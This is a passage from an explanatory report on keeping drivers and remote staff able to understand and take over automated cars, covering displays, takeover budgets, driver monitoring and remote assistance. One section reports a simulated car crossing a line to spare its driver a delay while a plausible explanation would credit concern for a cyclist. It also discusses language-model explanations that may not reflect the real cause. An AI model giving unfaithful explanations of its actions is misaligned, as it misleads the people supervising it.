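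Hentati and colleagues report evidence that warnings that combine several channels shorten reaction times, but that people find the repetition uncomfortable, and that frequent staged reminders can lower their trust and satisfaction. They add that drivers' needs differ. An older driver may want larger type and more time, a deaf driver cannot use a chime, and the urgency that people associate with a colour varies between cultures. Combined signals are therefore best kept for changes that require the driver to act. If a chime sounds at every brief gap in the lane markings, drivers will have learned to ignore it by the time the car stops steering.

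### Showing everything or showing a summary

If a designer tried to meet the duty of visibility by showing the state of every core component, reading the display could take a driver's eyes off the road for several seconds. The car behind the cyclist would need at least eight indicators, covering the cameras, radar, driving software, controls, driver monitoring, lane markings, weather and traffic messages. If each took half a second to read, checking them all would take four seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 56 metres. UNECE does not count the dashboard as part of the view needed for driving, so a driver who studied the display for five seconds would be warned to look at the road.

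A more selective display can also mislead drivers. Carsten and Martens discuss a Tesla display that drew surrounding vehicles and lane markings in detail. They thought it was better at building trust than at preparing drivers to intervene, because a level 2 driver needs to know what the car has not detected. The driver can learn this from the display only by comparing it with the road and noticing what is missing. They thought such a display would suit levels 3 and 4 better, where the driver has time to look at it.

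The opposite solution is a single indicator, whose meaning depends on how the software combines the components. If each of the eight components scores 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't, and only the front camera fails, the average is 0.875. That looks healthy, even though the car may be unable to detect the cyclist. Showing the lowest score avoids this problem, but then a fault in the rear radar turns the indicator red even when the car is following a cyclist and doesn't need the rear radar. After a few such alarms, the driver may stop reacting to red.

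One option is to base the indicator on the current manoeuvre, so that it reflects the rear radar when the car is about to change lanes and the front camera at all times. The designer then has to decide in advance which components matter for which manoeuvre, and will sometimes get it wrong. For example, a worn centre line may seem irrelevant when the car is staying behind a cyclist, but the car may use that line to work out where its own lane is.

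Describing the driver's task instead of the component's condition also helps. A driver told to "steer now" doesn't have to work out the consequences of "front camera degraded". Carsten and Martens list the questions a driver needs answered: whether the car is controlling speed, whether it is also steering, whether it can change lanes or handle a roundabout, whether the driver may look away, and whether the car will give a warning in time. They consider the SAE levels too coarse for a dashboard because a driver can't answer any of these questions from a level number. But a driver who sees only "steer now" doesn't learn why, and may be just as surprised next time, so the system can give the reason after the driver has acted.

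### Constant display, display on change, display on request

Choosing when to show information can also reduce the load. A constant display suits facts the driver may need at any moment, especially the active mode. It takes up space and people stop noticing it, but a driver who missed a mode change can still check it.

A signal that appears only when something changes draws the driver's attention when it is needed and does not distract the driver otherwise. But the car has to detect the change, so the driver gets no warning if the car misses it. The signal can also appear too often, for example on a road with patchy markings, where lane keeping might switch on and off every few seconds. UNECE requires manufacturers to prevent this rapid switching, but a car that waits two seconds to be sure the markings are gone would break the half-second limit that Hentati and colleagues cite.

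Information on request can be very detailed, since drivers choose when to read it. But they ask for it only when they suspect a problem. The Gothenburg drivers who kept cancelling level 2 would have used a button that explained why it was being cancelled, but someone who wrongly believed that level 2 was on would have had no reason to press it.

UNECE's rule on following distance lets manufacturers choose between showing a passenger car's current distance setting permanently and telling the driver once, on first activation, if the setting is below two seconds. The single notice keeps the display clearer, but a driver who is distracted at that moment may miss it.

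For most cars, it works best to show the mode at all times, use a sound or vibration to signal when the car stops performing a task, and give reasons and limits on request. Drivers also have to be able to understand the system in an unfamiliar car. Carsten and Martens point out that airline crews train on each type of aircraft, while someone who rents a car usually gets no training, and manufacturers do not share a standard set of symbols or switches.

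### Displays of confidence

Even if a car cannot report what it has missed, it could show a confidence score for what it detects. Perception software commonly attaches such a score to each detection. Engineers call these scores calibrated if they match actual accuracy, so that nine out of ten detections with 90% confidence are correct.

A detector's confidence can be well calibrated on average but wrong in particular conditions. Suppose a detector gives 90% confidence to a set of detections, eight in nine of them made in daylight and the rest at dusk. If 95% of the daylight detections and 50% of the dusk detections are correct, exactly 90% are correct overall. The driver sees 90% in both conditions, even though only half the detections at dusk are correct. The driver also sees no confidence figure for a cyclist the detector misses, because only detections receive one.

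Carsten and Martens discuss a proposal for a "health bar" that would show the technical reliability of a self-driving vehicle. They doubt that a failing system can usefully diagnose itself. They note that current displays often mark the lane lines as detected while the car is driving out of the lane, and do not predict that the car will be unable to cope a fraction of a second later.

A confidence bar would also be hard to act on. A level 2 driver has to watch the road whether the bar shows 95% or 85%, and a high reading might encourage them to stop watching. Confidence is more useful when the designer ties it to a change in the car's behaviour. If the car becomes less sure about the lane, it can slow down, leave more room, or ask the driver to steer while there is still time. This gives the driver a clear task and requires the manufacturer to choose and justify the threshold.

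### Does an explanation give the real cause?

Cars that use language models can describe their driving in sentences such as "I am staying behind because the line is solid," which are easier to understand than a row of symbols. But it is hard to know whether the solid line actually affected the car's decision to stay behind.

Whether a car's explanation is accurate depends on how the car produces it. When a fixed rule causes an event, the software can take the explanation from its own record. "Lane keeping is off because you braked" is accurate if the program that switched it off also wrote the message. A separate model that describes the manoeuvre based on the scene has no access to that record. If engineers trained it on sentences by human observers, it produces explanations that an observer would find reasonable. The accuracy is harder to judge when a single network generates both the explanation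 and the manoeuvre, because the explanation may influence the driving, or both may result from something the explanation omits.

A plausible explanation of a car's behaviour can be badly wrong. Someone describing a video of Suryana and colleagues' simulated car crossing the line might well have written that it moved out to give the cyclist room. That explanation fits everything visible, but the driver's low score triggered the manoeuvre. A driver who believed the explanation would think the car crossed the line for the cyclist's benefit, when it did so to spare the driver a delay.

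Engineers can test an explanation by changing the cause it names, much as *CARE-Drive* tests decisions. To check the sentence about the solid line:

1. Run the scene in simulation and record the manoeuvre and the explanation.
2. Replace the solid line with a dashed one, change nothing else, and run it again.
3. Restore the line and change something that the explanation did not mention, such as a van in the distance.

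If the car passes in the second step and stays behind in the third, the explanation has some support. If it stays behind with a dashed line and passes when the van disappears, the explanation was wrong.

The test can miss a real reason when an action has two sufficient causes. With a solid line and an oncoming car, removing only the line changes nothing because the car is reason enough to wait, though the line may also have been a real reason. Engineers would have to remove the two separately and together, and each additional candidate doubles the number of combinations. They also have to keep the edited scene natural enough that the network doesn't react to signs of editing.

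A wrong explanation can harm tracing more than no explanation. A driver who has read "because the line is solid" several times will reasonably conclude that the car respects solid lines, and may pay less attention on a road where it doesn't. Until tests like this are routine, it would be safer for the car to report what is in its own records, such as the mode, the planned manoeuvre and any rule that took effect, and to leave out reasons that nobody has checked.

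### What regulators and safety ratings require

A UNECE regulation, in force since September 2024, lists what a level 2 system must tell the driver. Euro NCAP, the European organisation that publishes consumer safety ratings, awards points for similar information in its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (July 2026). The table compares the regulation's original text with the "system status" part of the protocol.

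| Kind of status | Required by UNECE | Rewarded by Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Active mode | Whether the system is active or in stand-by, in a form that no one could mistake for automated driving | A constant indicator in the driver's line of sight, and a signal when the mode changes |
| Responsibility | Any specific action the driver must take; messages that encourage understanding of the driver's tasks | Nothing here, though the system's name and handbook earn points elsewhere |
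| Perception | The speed limit that the system has determined | An indicator for the vehicle ahead |
| Next action | Manoeuvres under way, and those the system proposes | Nothing |
| Confidence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Edge of the operational design domain | Boundaries that the system detects, on reaching them and beforehand | A signal when poor conditions reduce the assistance, but no advance notice |
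| Failure | Detected failures, and which features still work | A signal when a failure reduces the assistance |

UNECE's list covers only "detected" boundaries and failures, so a manufacturer complies if the car reports every one it finds. UNECE also acknowledges that neither the regulation nor the authority that approves a car can guarantee that drivers study and understand the information they receive.

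Euro NCAP awards 25 points for system status, 20 for the constant indicator and five for signalling changes. Half of those five are for alerting drivers when assistance decreases, with a vibration if their hands are on the wheel or a sound if their hands are off. A manufacturer therefore loses 2.5 points if the system deactivates without this alert, but ten if the system's name includes "pilot" or "auto". The name may affect what buyers believe for years, but 2.5 points still seems low for an alert given when the driver has to start steering.

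The protocol's balance principle is a better feature. Euro NCAP scores how much the car assists and how well it keeps the driver engaged, including by showing system status, and counts the lower score, so a manufacturer cannot make up for a poor interface with more capable steering. The resulting grade is separate from Euro NCAP's star rating, so buyers who look only at the stars may not see it. Euro NCAP has also added the placement, clarity and ease of use of a car's controls and displays to its 2026 safety tests.

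The UN rules are changing quickly. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes a first series of amendments, since adopted, that provides for cars that start manoeuvres themselves and cars that skip some requests to hold the wheel. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a later amendment removed references to system-initiated manoeuvres to avoid misreadings, so a design team has to check which version applies to its car. A proposal of April 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let cars withhold requests to hold the wheel at up to 130 km/h on roads that resemble motorways. Meanwhile, a UN working party has approved a draft second series and sent it to the forum that decides, according to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs. Norway's representative welcomed the draft's stricter driver monitoring but warned that hands-off driving and system-initiated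 manoeuvres may bring assistance too close to automated driving.

This matters for mode confusion because whether the driver holds the wheel has been one of the clearest differences between levels 2 and 3. Five of the 16 drivers in Gothenburg let go of the wheel at level 2 when they should have held it. If holding the wheel becomes optional at level 2, the car will feel the same in both modes, and a driver will have to tell from the display alone whether it is safe to look away.

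## Making sure the driver can take over in time

If holding the wheel becomes optional at level 2, more drivers will have their hands free when the car reaches a limit. A level 3 driver may also be reading or watching a film. The car signals that the driver must resume driving by issuing a takeover request. The time budget is the time from this request until someone must have acted.

### From the first warning to a stationary car

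A handover has up to seven steps:

1. The car detects that it is reaching a limit, such as roadworks or a failing sensor.
2. It warns the driver.
3. The driver notices the warning and looks at the road.
4. The driver works out what is happening, including what is behind and beside the car.
5. The driver decides what to do.
6. The driver steers, brakes or accelerates.
7. If the driver does nothing, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means that it moves to a safer state, usually by slowing down and stopping.

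Drivers start many level 2 interventions themselves, without a request from the car, according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026).

*PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) divides the driver's part in a takeover into perception, awareness, decision and action, which may overlap. Awareness and decision matter in its simulator test because a driver who grabs the wheel and swerves by reflex will get many of the scenes wrong. The car drives itself at 100 km/h on a three-lane motorway for about 45 seconds while the driver does another task, then issues a takeover request 221 metres, or eight seconds, before a possible obstacle. This happens 12 times in about 15 minutes. In eight of the scenes, something blocks the lane and the driver has to work out whether to move left or right, and by one lane or two. In four of those eight,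 a faster car is approaching from behind, so the driver must brake before changing lanes. In the other four scenes, no lane change is needed.

Researchers often measure how soon the driver takes the controls, which is simpler than measuring when the driver first responds usefully to the traffic. University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* describes a system called DeepTake, which measures takeover time from the alarm until the driver presses two buttons on the steering wheel, and rates the quality of the takeover separately. Suppose a driver at 120 km/h grips the wheel and presses the buttons 2.5 seconds after the alarm, notices a van in the next lane after 5 seconds and brakes after 6. The takeover time is 2.5 seconds, in which the car travels 83 metres, but the car travels 200 metres before the driver brakes.

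### How far the car travels in the meantime

Takeover times vary from 2 to 26 seconds, according to research by Eriksson and Stanton that Calvert and colleagues cite. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 67 metres in 2 seconds and about 870 metres in 26. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports much shorter averages, from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, for 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. But averages don't show how slow the slow drivers were, and a car has to be safe for them too. The review adds that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, which are widely used in research.

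Sensors do not detect objects far enough ahead to give a slow driver time to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for level 3 lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. It requires a car approved for 60 km/h to detect objects at least 46 metres ahead. For 120 km/h the minimum is 130 metres, which the car covers in 3.9 seconds at that speed. Manufacturers can fit sensors with a longer range.

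Suppose a car detects a blocked lane at 130 metres and leaves the braking to the driver. A driver who brakes after 0.83 seconds has about 102 metres left and can stop by braking firmly, at 5.4 m/s². A driver who brakes after 3.10 seconds has 27 metres left and would need to brake at 21 m/s², about twice what tyres can achieve on a dry road.

The regulation therefore requires the car to be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. At 5 m/s², the braking rate used to calculate the minimum ranges, stopping from 120 km/h takes 111 metres. That leaves the car 19 metres, or just over half a second, to react. On a slippery road it can't brake as hard, so it has to lower its maximum speed.

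### What the ten-second rule requires

The original version of Regulation 157 allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The current series of amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h. The table shows what the car must do if the driver ignores a request to take over at 120 km/h, assuming that the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes steadily at 4 m/s², the maximum the regulation recommends for this manoeuvre.

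| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning more urgent and adds a vibration or similar signal | 133 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on its hazard lights | 333 m |
| About 18 seconds | Comes to a standstill | 472 m |

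Under the regulation, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds after a takeover request before it begins to stop. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down, so the ten seconds are not a deadline, although people often describe them as one. If a driver needed 26 seconds to take over, the car would already have been stationary for almost eight seconds. After a severe failure of the automation or the vehicle, however, the car may begin to stop immediately, so the driver is not guaranteed ten seconds.

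If the car knows about a limit in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the request early enough to stop before reaching it. Under the table's assumptions, that is at least 472 metres ahead, more than three times the minimum sensor range, so the car needs a map or a message from outside. The regulation treats roadworks as an unplanned event, for which the car issues the request on detection. A road authority that transmitted the position of its roadworks could give the driver several hundred metres more warning without changing the sensors.

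The car can also gain time by slowing down during the request, which the regulation permits. If it brakes at 2 m/s² for five seconds and then holds its speed, it covers 258 metres in the first ten seconds instead of 333. But traffic behind has to slow down too, even if the driver was about to take over.

Stopping is safer only if the car stops in a sensible place. The United Nations requires the car to choose the stopping place that reduces risk most under the circumstances. Cars that use the system above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach that place. But traffic, a failed sensor or the lack of a hard shoulder can still make the minimal risk manoeuvre end in a motorway lane, where the stopped car is an obstacle to drivers approaching from behind.

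In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A treaty notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, started a six-month period after which the new regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are approved under the new regulation.

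This could change the status of the ten seconds. The law firm Sidley notes that a related draft global technical regulation sets general performance requirements but no quantitative ones. Under such rules, a manufacturer could argue for a time budget that suits its own car and drivers. That would be an improvement if the evidence were good, but an approval authority would have to judge that evidence, whereas now it can just measure the time.

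### How people use the time they have

Many experiments use time budgets shorter than ten seconds. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), for example, describes a simulator experiment in which the takeover request came 7 seconds before a collision site, at 100 km/h, while participants were busy with a memory task. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* classes budgets of up to 8 seconds as highly urgent and those between 8 and 15 seconds as moderately urgent.

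A British study tested the ten-second takeover period more directly. For the Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), researchers put 97 people in simulators and had them do things such as read a magazine, play a phone game or eat popcorn. The car then prompted them to take over because of roadworks or congestion. Nobody had told them about the ten-second rule. According to the Institute of Transport Administration's *DfT concern over 10-second rule for all-lane keeping systems* (2025), many tried to take over quickly, but some took longer than ten seconds. The department concluded that this variability "raises concerns about the adequacy of the 10-second takeover period".

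Taking over slowly was not necessarily a fault, since some of the slow participants were disengaging carefully from what they were doing. Fast takeovers may be more worrying, because phone users took back control sooner but often kept using the phone as they began to drive, and may not have understood what they had to do. Participants in general looked at the road, the speedometer and the instrument panel but rarely at the mirrors, so they could have taken over well within ten seconds and still changed lanes into another car.

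An earlier literature review by TRL (2021), a transport research organisation, found strong evidence that tasks on a handheld device lengthen takeover time. This seems to contradict the British result for phones, though the studies may have measured different points in the handover. Both results suggest that such tasks make the takeover worse. TRL also found that drivers seem to keep some awareness of the traffic when their task lets them glance at the road now and then. Restricting which activities are allowed might therefore help more than giving drivers a few extra seconds to take over.

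### A crash two to four seconds after the warning

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in the Chinese province of Anhui, killing three people. Roadworks had closed part of the road. According to a timeline Xiaomi published a few days later from the car's data, the car was travelling at 116 km/h using driver assistance that needed constant supervision. At 22:44:24 it warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. By 22:44:25 the driver had taken over and was steering and braking. The car struck the barrier between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28. Its last confirmed speed before the impact was about 97 km/h.

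The driver responded in about a second, close to the fastest averages in the research. At 116 km/h, a car travels 64 metres in two seconds and 129 metres in four without braking. Stopping from that speed at 5 m/s² takes 104 metres. If the true interval was near two seconds, no ordinary driver who relied on the warning could have stopped in time.

Because this was level 2 assistance, the driver was formally responsible throughout. The timeline also records a prompt to hold the wheel about eight minutes earlier. But the timeline comes from the manufacturer, which had an interest in showing that the driver was in control at the moment of impact. It doesn't establish where the driver was looking or what the driver expected the car to do.

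### Counting what drivers have to be able to do

In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) tried to quantify how automation changes the driver's job by counting the behaviours that each SAE level requires of a newly licensed European driver. They used the engineer Jens Rasmussen's classification of behaviour as skill-based (automatic, such as steering), rule-based (following a learned rule, such as giving way) or knowledge-based (reasoning through an unfamiliar situation).

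| Behaviour | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 128 | 127 to 114 | 114 | 114 to 43 |
| Rule-based | 254 | 255 to 250 | 250 | 250 to 66 |
| Knowledge-based | 65 | 65 to 81 | 81 | 81 to 34 |

(The ranges depend on which functions the car has and where it can use them. The lowest figure for knowledge-based behaviour at level 3 is a rough estimate.)

The researchers took the 128 skills from a European list of what candidates need to pass a driving test, the 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on road traffic, and the 65 knowledge-based behaviours from descriptions of advanced driving courses. They found almost no research on how automation affects these lists as a whole. They therefore went through eight assistance systems on the market, removed the behaviours that each system takes over, and added new ones, such as knowing which tasks the car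 handles and when it is safe to do something else.

From level 0 to level 2, the required skills fall from 128 to 114, while the knowledge-based behaviours rise from 65 to 81. The three rows total 447 behaviours at level 0 and 445 at level 2. By this count, the driver of a level 2 car has almost as much to master as before, and more of it is reasoning about unfamiliar situations. The car takes over tasks people already do well, such as keeping a steady speed, and leaves the harder ones to the driver.

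At level 3, a driver on an easy stretch may use as few as 43 of the 128 skills, but needs the full set when taking over. Automatic skills can fade with disuse until the driver has to think about them, and the time allowed for taking over may be too short for that. Heikoop and colleagues conclude that using the human driver as the fallback "appears misplaced".

The counts alone do not support that conclusion. Checking the oil and performing an emergency stop each count as one skill, so losing 14 skills could be trivial or serious. The total also depends on how finely the source documents divide a task. The examples behind the level 1 count include automatic emergency braking, which SAE International treats as an active safety system that can be present at level 0. Heikoop and colleagues did not observe any drivers, and they acknowledge that they measured quantity and not quality, that they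 did not test the framework empirically and that the figures for higher levels are partly speculative. The table is a useful list of what a driver might need to practise, but it includes no estimate of how quickly a particular driver will cope with a takeover.

### What driver monitoring measures

Driver monitoring is meant to tell the car whether the person can still do their part. Each signal measures only a piece of this.

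| Signal | What it indicates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Touch or force on the wheel | A hand is on the wheel | A driver who is looking elsewhere, or a light grip that the sensor doesn't register |
| Direction of gaze or head | The driver is facing the road | A driver who is daydreaming or has misunderstood the scene |
| Blinking and eye closure | The driver is awake | An alert driver who is absorbed in a film |
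| Posture, seat and belt | The driver is in a position to reach the controls | A driver who has fallen asleep sitting up |

None of these signals measures whether the driver understands what the car will do. A driver can face the road with both hands on the wheel and wrongly believe that the car will stop for the barrier ahead. This mode confusion produces the same readings as correct supervision until the driver should have acted.

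The United Nations sets different tests for driver availability and attentiveness. While the level 3 system drives, the car must have detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. Someone reading a book passes this test, as they should at level 3.

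If a driver loses consciousness, the car may take more than a minute to stop and cover nearly two kilometres. The last signs of availability can remain valid for 30 seconds, the warning can last another 15, the request to take over lasts at least ten, and braking from 120 km/h takes about eight. This delay is tolerable if the automation can drive safely throughout, as level 3 requires. It would be far too long at level 2, where only the driver is watching the road.

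After the car asks the driver to take over, taking hold of the wheel ends the automated mode only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive. The driver must be looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or facing the driving task. This prevents someone from taking over by gripping the wheel while still reading. But any one of these signs is enough, so a driver who never checks the mirrors can pass.

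Evidence from real driving suggests that drivers adapt to whatever the car measures. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, published a study in which 14 people each drove a Tesla for about a month. The car judged attention from force on the steering wheel. The drivers learned to respond before the reminders escalated, but they also spent more time looking away or doing other things around the reminders. The monitoring got them to put force on the wheel but did not reliably restore their attention. The sample was small, and nudging the wheel would have been less likely to satisfy a camera, so the study is a stronger argument against force sensors than against monitoring in general.

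The problem is likely to grow at level 2. Newer assistance systems can control steering and speed for longer periods while the driver still has to stay alert (Department for Transport, 2026). Longer periods of supervising with nothing to do dull drivers' attention and give them more practice at passing the monitor's checks.

### The car's own screen

Manufacturers can make a driver's task harder by adding features unrelated to driving. From December 2020, some Teslas let people play video games on the front touchscreen while the car was moving. The feature was intended for passengers, but the driver could see and reach the screen. In December 2021, the American road safety agency opened an investigation covering about 580,000 cars, and Tesla agreed to lock the games while the car was moving.

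These cars had at most level 2 assistance, under which the driver must not play games. At level 3, playing a game on the car's screen can be legitimate, and the car can interrupt it. Regulation 157 requires the car to suspend such activities on its own displays as soon as it issues a takeover request. This removes the distraction and warns the driver on the screen they are looking at.

A phone does not go dark as the car's screen does. Phone users in the British study often carried on during the takeover, so a driver who plays on the car's screen may be easier to bring back to driving than one who plays on a phone. A total ban on games at level 3 could therefore push people towards phones, which are harder to control. The Tesla case also shows why a design team has to include the entertainment software in its list of components, even though the car can drive without it.

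### Can training solve the problem?

Santoni de Sio and colleagues report on a focus group of Dutch driving examiners, who did not want monitoring to be a key driving task or a part of future driver training. The examiners argued that monitoring well takes extensive training and personal characteristics that not everybody has. They wanted assistance to be intuitive and easy. Some doubted that people can learn such tasks through lessons at all and preferred learning by experience, which leaves open who is responsible while the driver is still inexperienced.

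Eleven examiners are too few to establish what people can learn, but experience on ships supports their concern. Calvert and colleagues report that operators of dynamic positioning, which automatically holds a ship in place, described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic". When something went wrong, many alarms sounded and the operators, who unlike most car owners were professionals, struggled to get an overview.

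Training may work better for the takeover itself than for monitoring. Drivers can practise checking the mirrors, choosing a lane and braking before they steer. In one of two small pilot studies that Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe, lane keeping after takeover requests improved over 81 repetitions. The only participant was a researcher, so this is weak evidence of how much practice other drivers would need, but it does suggest that a single demonstration at a dealership won't be enough. If the automation works well, owners will also get few chances to practise on the road, and regular simulator sessions would be a lot to ask of every driver.

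### Sharing control, trading control or doing without a handover

Under shared control, the driver and the automation steer together. The driver stays physically involved and can take over gradually by steering more firmly, but can't do other tasks at the same time. Drivers may still be inattentive, since their hands can follow the wheel while they think about something else.

Traded control frees the driver for longer but concentrates the difficulty in the few seconds of the handover, so the details of the switch matter a great deal. Under Regulation 157, pressing the brake without holding the wheel does not end the automated mode. The car slows down, keeps steering and issues a takeover request. If braking alone switched off the automated steering, nobody would be steering the car.

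The regulation also forbids the car from switching from level 3 to another mode that continuously steers or controls speed. Such a switch would leave the driver unsure which functions are still on. But the regulation allows a function that gradually reduces steering support after the handover, so that the driver can get used to steering again. A car with traded control can therefore share control briefly when sharing helps most.

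The remaining option is a car that never needs the driver to take over. Some companies, including Waymo, have skipped level 3 for this reason, according to the Institute of Transport Administration. The car still has to respond whenever it reaches a limit, so the minimal risk manoeuvre becomes an ordinary part of driving rather than a last resort. The car has to find a safe place to stop, even in the rain with a damaged sensor.

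GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a proposal under which automated driving features, with or without a fallback user, would have to aim to stop in a safe location that complies with the traffic rules. Applying the same requirement to both is sensible, because a car with a fallback user needs this manoeuvre when that person fails to respond. In a level 3 car with a good safe stop, a successful takeover lets the journey continue, whereas a level 2 car depends on the driver to prevent a crash.

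Without a handover, somebody other than the driver has to satisfy the tracing condition, and Heikoop and colleagues suggest designers or control room operators. Designers have months to consider a decision, but an operator may have only seconds. A remote operator who must steer a moving car past an obstacle has less time than a driver would, because of the delay in the video link, and cannot feel the road. The car should therefore be stationary, or able to carry on safely, before it sends a remote operator a request for help.

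## Giving people outside the car information and influence

When nobody in the car has to drive, both duties shift to people outside it. Remote staff need to understand the car well enough to respond to its requests. Police officers and road workers need to be able to stop or reroute it. Road authorities and designers can also influence it, but usually long before the trip.

### Advising a car and driving it

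In remote driving, a person continuously steers and brakes the car while watching video from it. In remote assistance, the car's software drives, and the person supplies information or advice.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared its staff to dispatchers who advise human drivers. May Mobility's staff suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. Motional's cars typically stop and send staff a description of the situation and a proposed plan. Staff then accept the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area.

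Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely in service. As a last resort, they can take control of a car moving at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h) and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the outer lane of a fast road, an agent can make it move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo stated in its letter that nobody had used the tool outside training.

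All seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This protects people if the car detects the danger, as in Waymo's example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. But a car often requests help because it cannot reliably identify what it has detected, so this protection is weakest in the situations where advice is most needed.

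In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. Either the Waymo car had not detected the stop arms or its software gave more weight to the agent's answer.

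Waymo's agents typically deal with a request in seconds and then take one from another car, rather than following one car through its trip. If an agent can't see the bus's lights clearly, they need to be able to answer "I can't tell", and the car should then keep waiting. Tracing therefore depends heavily on the designers who word the questions and decide what the car does with each answer.

### What reaches remote staff, and how late

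Zoox's staff can see what the car detects and what it intends to do next. Motional's staff can access the exterior cameras and sensors but not those in the cabin. Staff need the camera images as well as the car's detections, because the detections omit anything the car has missed.

All of this arrives with a delay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares the companies' one-way network delays. The last column shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h during each company's longest listed delay.

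| Company | Typical delay | Worst case | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms | 6.9 m |
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 ms | Not published | 2.1 m |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | Not published | 3.5 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published | 2.8 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not published | 4.2 m |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms | 4.6 m |
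| Aurora, Tesla | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

The senator's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A remote driver sees the result of each steering movement late and may correct an error that has already changed. At Tesla's limit of 16 km/h, the car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. If the video freezes for a second, the car travels 4.5 metres while the remote driver cannot see the road. The low limit is sensible, but outsiders cannot judge whether it is low enough without knowing Tesla's delay.

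For advice, the time a person takes to understand the scene matters more than network delay. If the network takes 0.15 seconds each way and the agent takes five seconds, the advice reaches the car 5.3 seconds after the scene it is based on. A cyclist riding at 14 km/h has moved about 21 metres by then. Moving the agent from Michigan to the Philippines adds only 0.2 seconds to the round trip.

About half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas. The senator's office criticises the company for this, partly because of this delay and partly because those staff need only a local driving licence. The licensing objection is stronger, since traffic rules differ between countries. But the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan, so moving every job to the United States would not have prevented that mistake.

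If the connection fails, the companies rely on the car to reach a safe state on its own. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a place to pull over, and Aurora's trucks can leave the freeway. This works if the car needed advice only to continue its trip. If it has already driven into a closed road and can't find a way out, staff who might have helped can no longer reach it. Staff also need to know when an image is old, because a frozen image of a clear road looks just like a live one.

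### When many cars ask for help at once

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week, which is about 34 rides per agent per hour. If every ride led to one request that took a minute, agents would be busy a little over half the time.

An average like this is a poor guide to what happens when many cars need help at once. Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights in part of a city and 300 cars request help within a minute. If each request takes one minute, 70 agents need more than four minutes to answer them all. The wait would be longer in practice, because Waymo certifies agents separately for different kinds of request and some agents would still be needed for other cities. Cars waiting in the road also block one another, which makes later requests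 harder to resolve.

DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut led to public scrutiny of driverless cars in San Francisco.

Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can transfer requests between centres, bring in more people or reduce the number of cars available to passengers. Reducing the number of cars limits later requests but does not help cars that are already stuck. Waymo can move work between its four sites, which protects it better against the failure of one site than against a sudden rise in requests everywhere.

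All seven companies refused to disclose how often staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo argues that the number of requests is misleading because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to using the number to measure autonomy, but city officials still need to know how long a blocked car might wait for help. A more useful figure would be the longest wait when, for example, a tenth of the fleet requests help in the same minute. Companies could measure this in a drill and publish the result without revealing much about their software.

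### Gestures, cones and parked patrol cars

A road worker's raised hand, a row of cones and a patrol car parked across a lane all signal what someone wants drivers to do. An automated car can detect each of them accurately and still fail to identify the instruction.

Cones are often far enough apart for a car to drive between them, so the planner can find a path through the gap if it treats each cone as a separate obstacle. The workers want the whole row to act as a wall, even where the wind has knocked two cones over.

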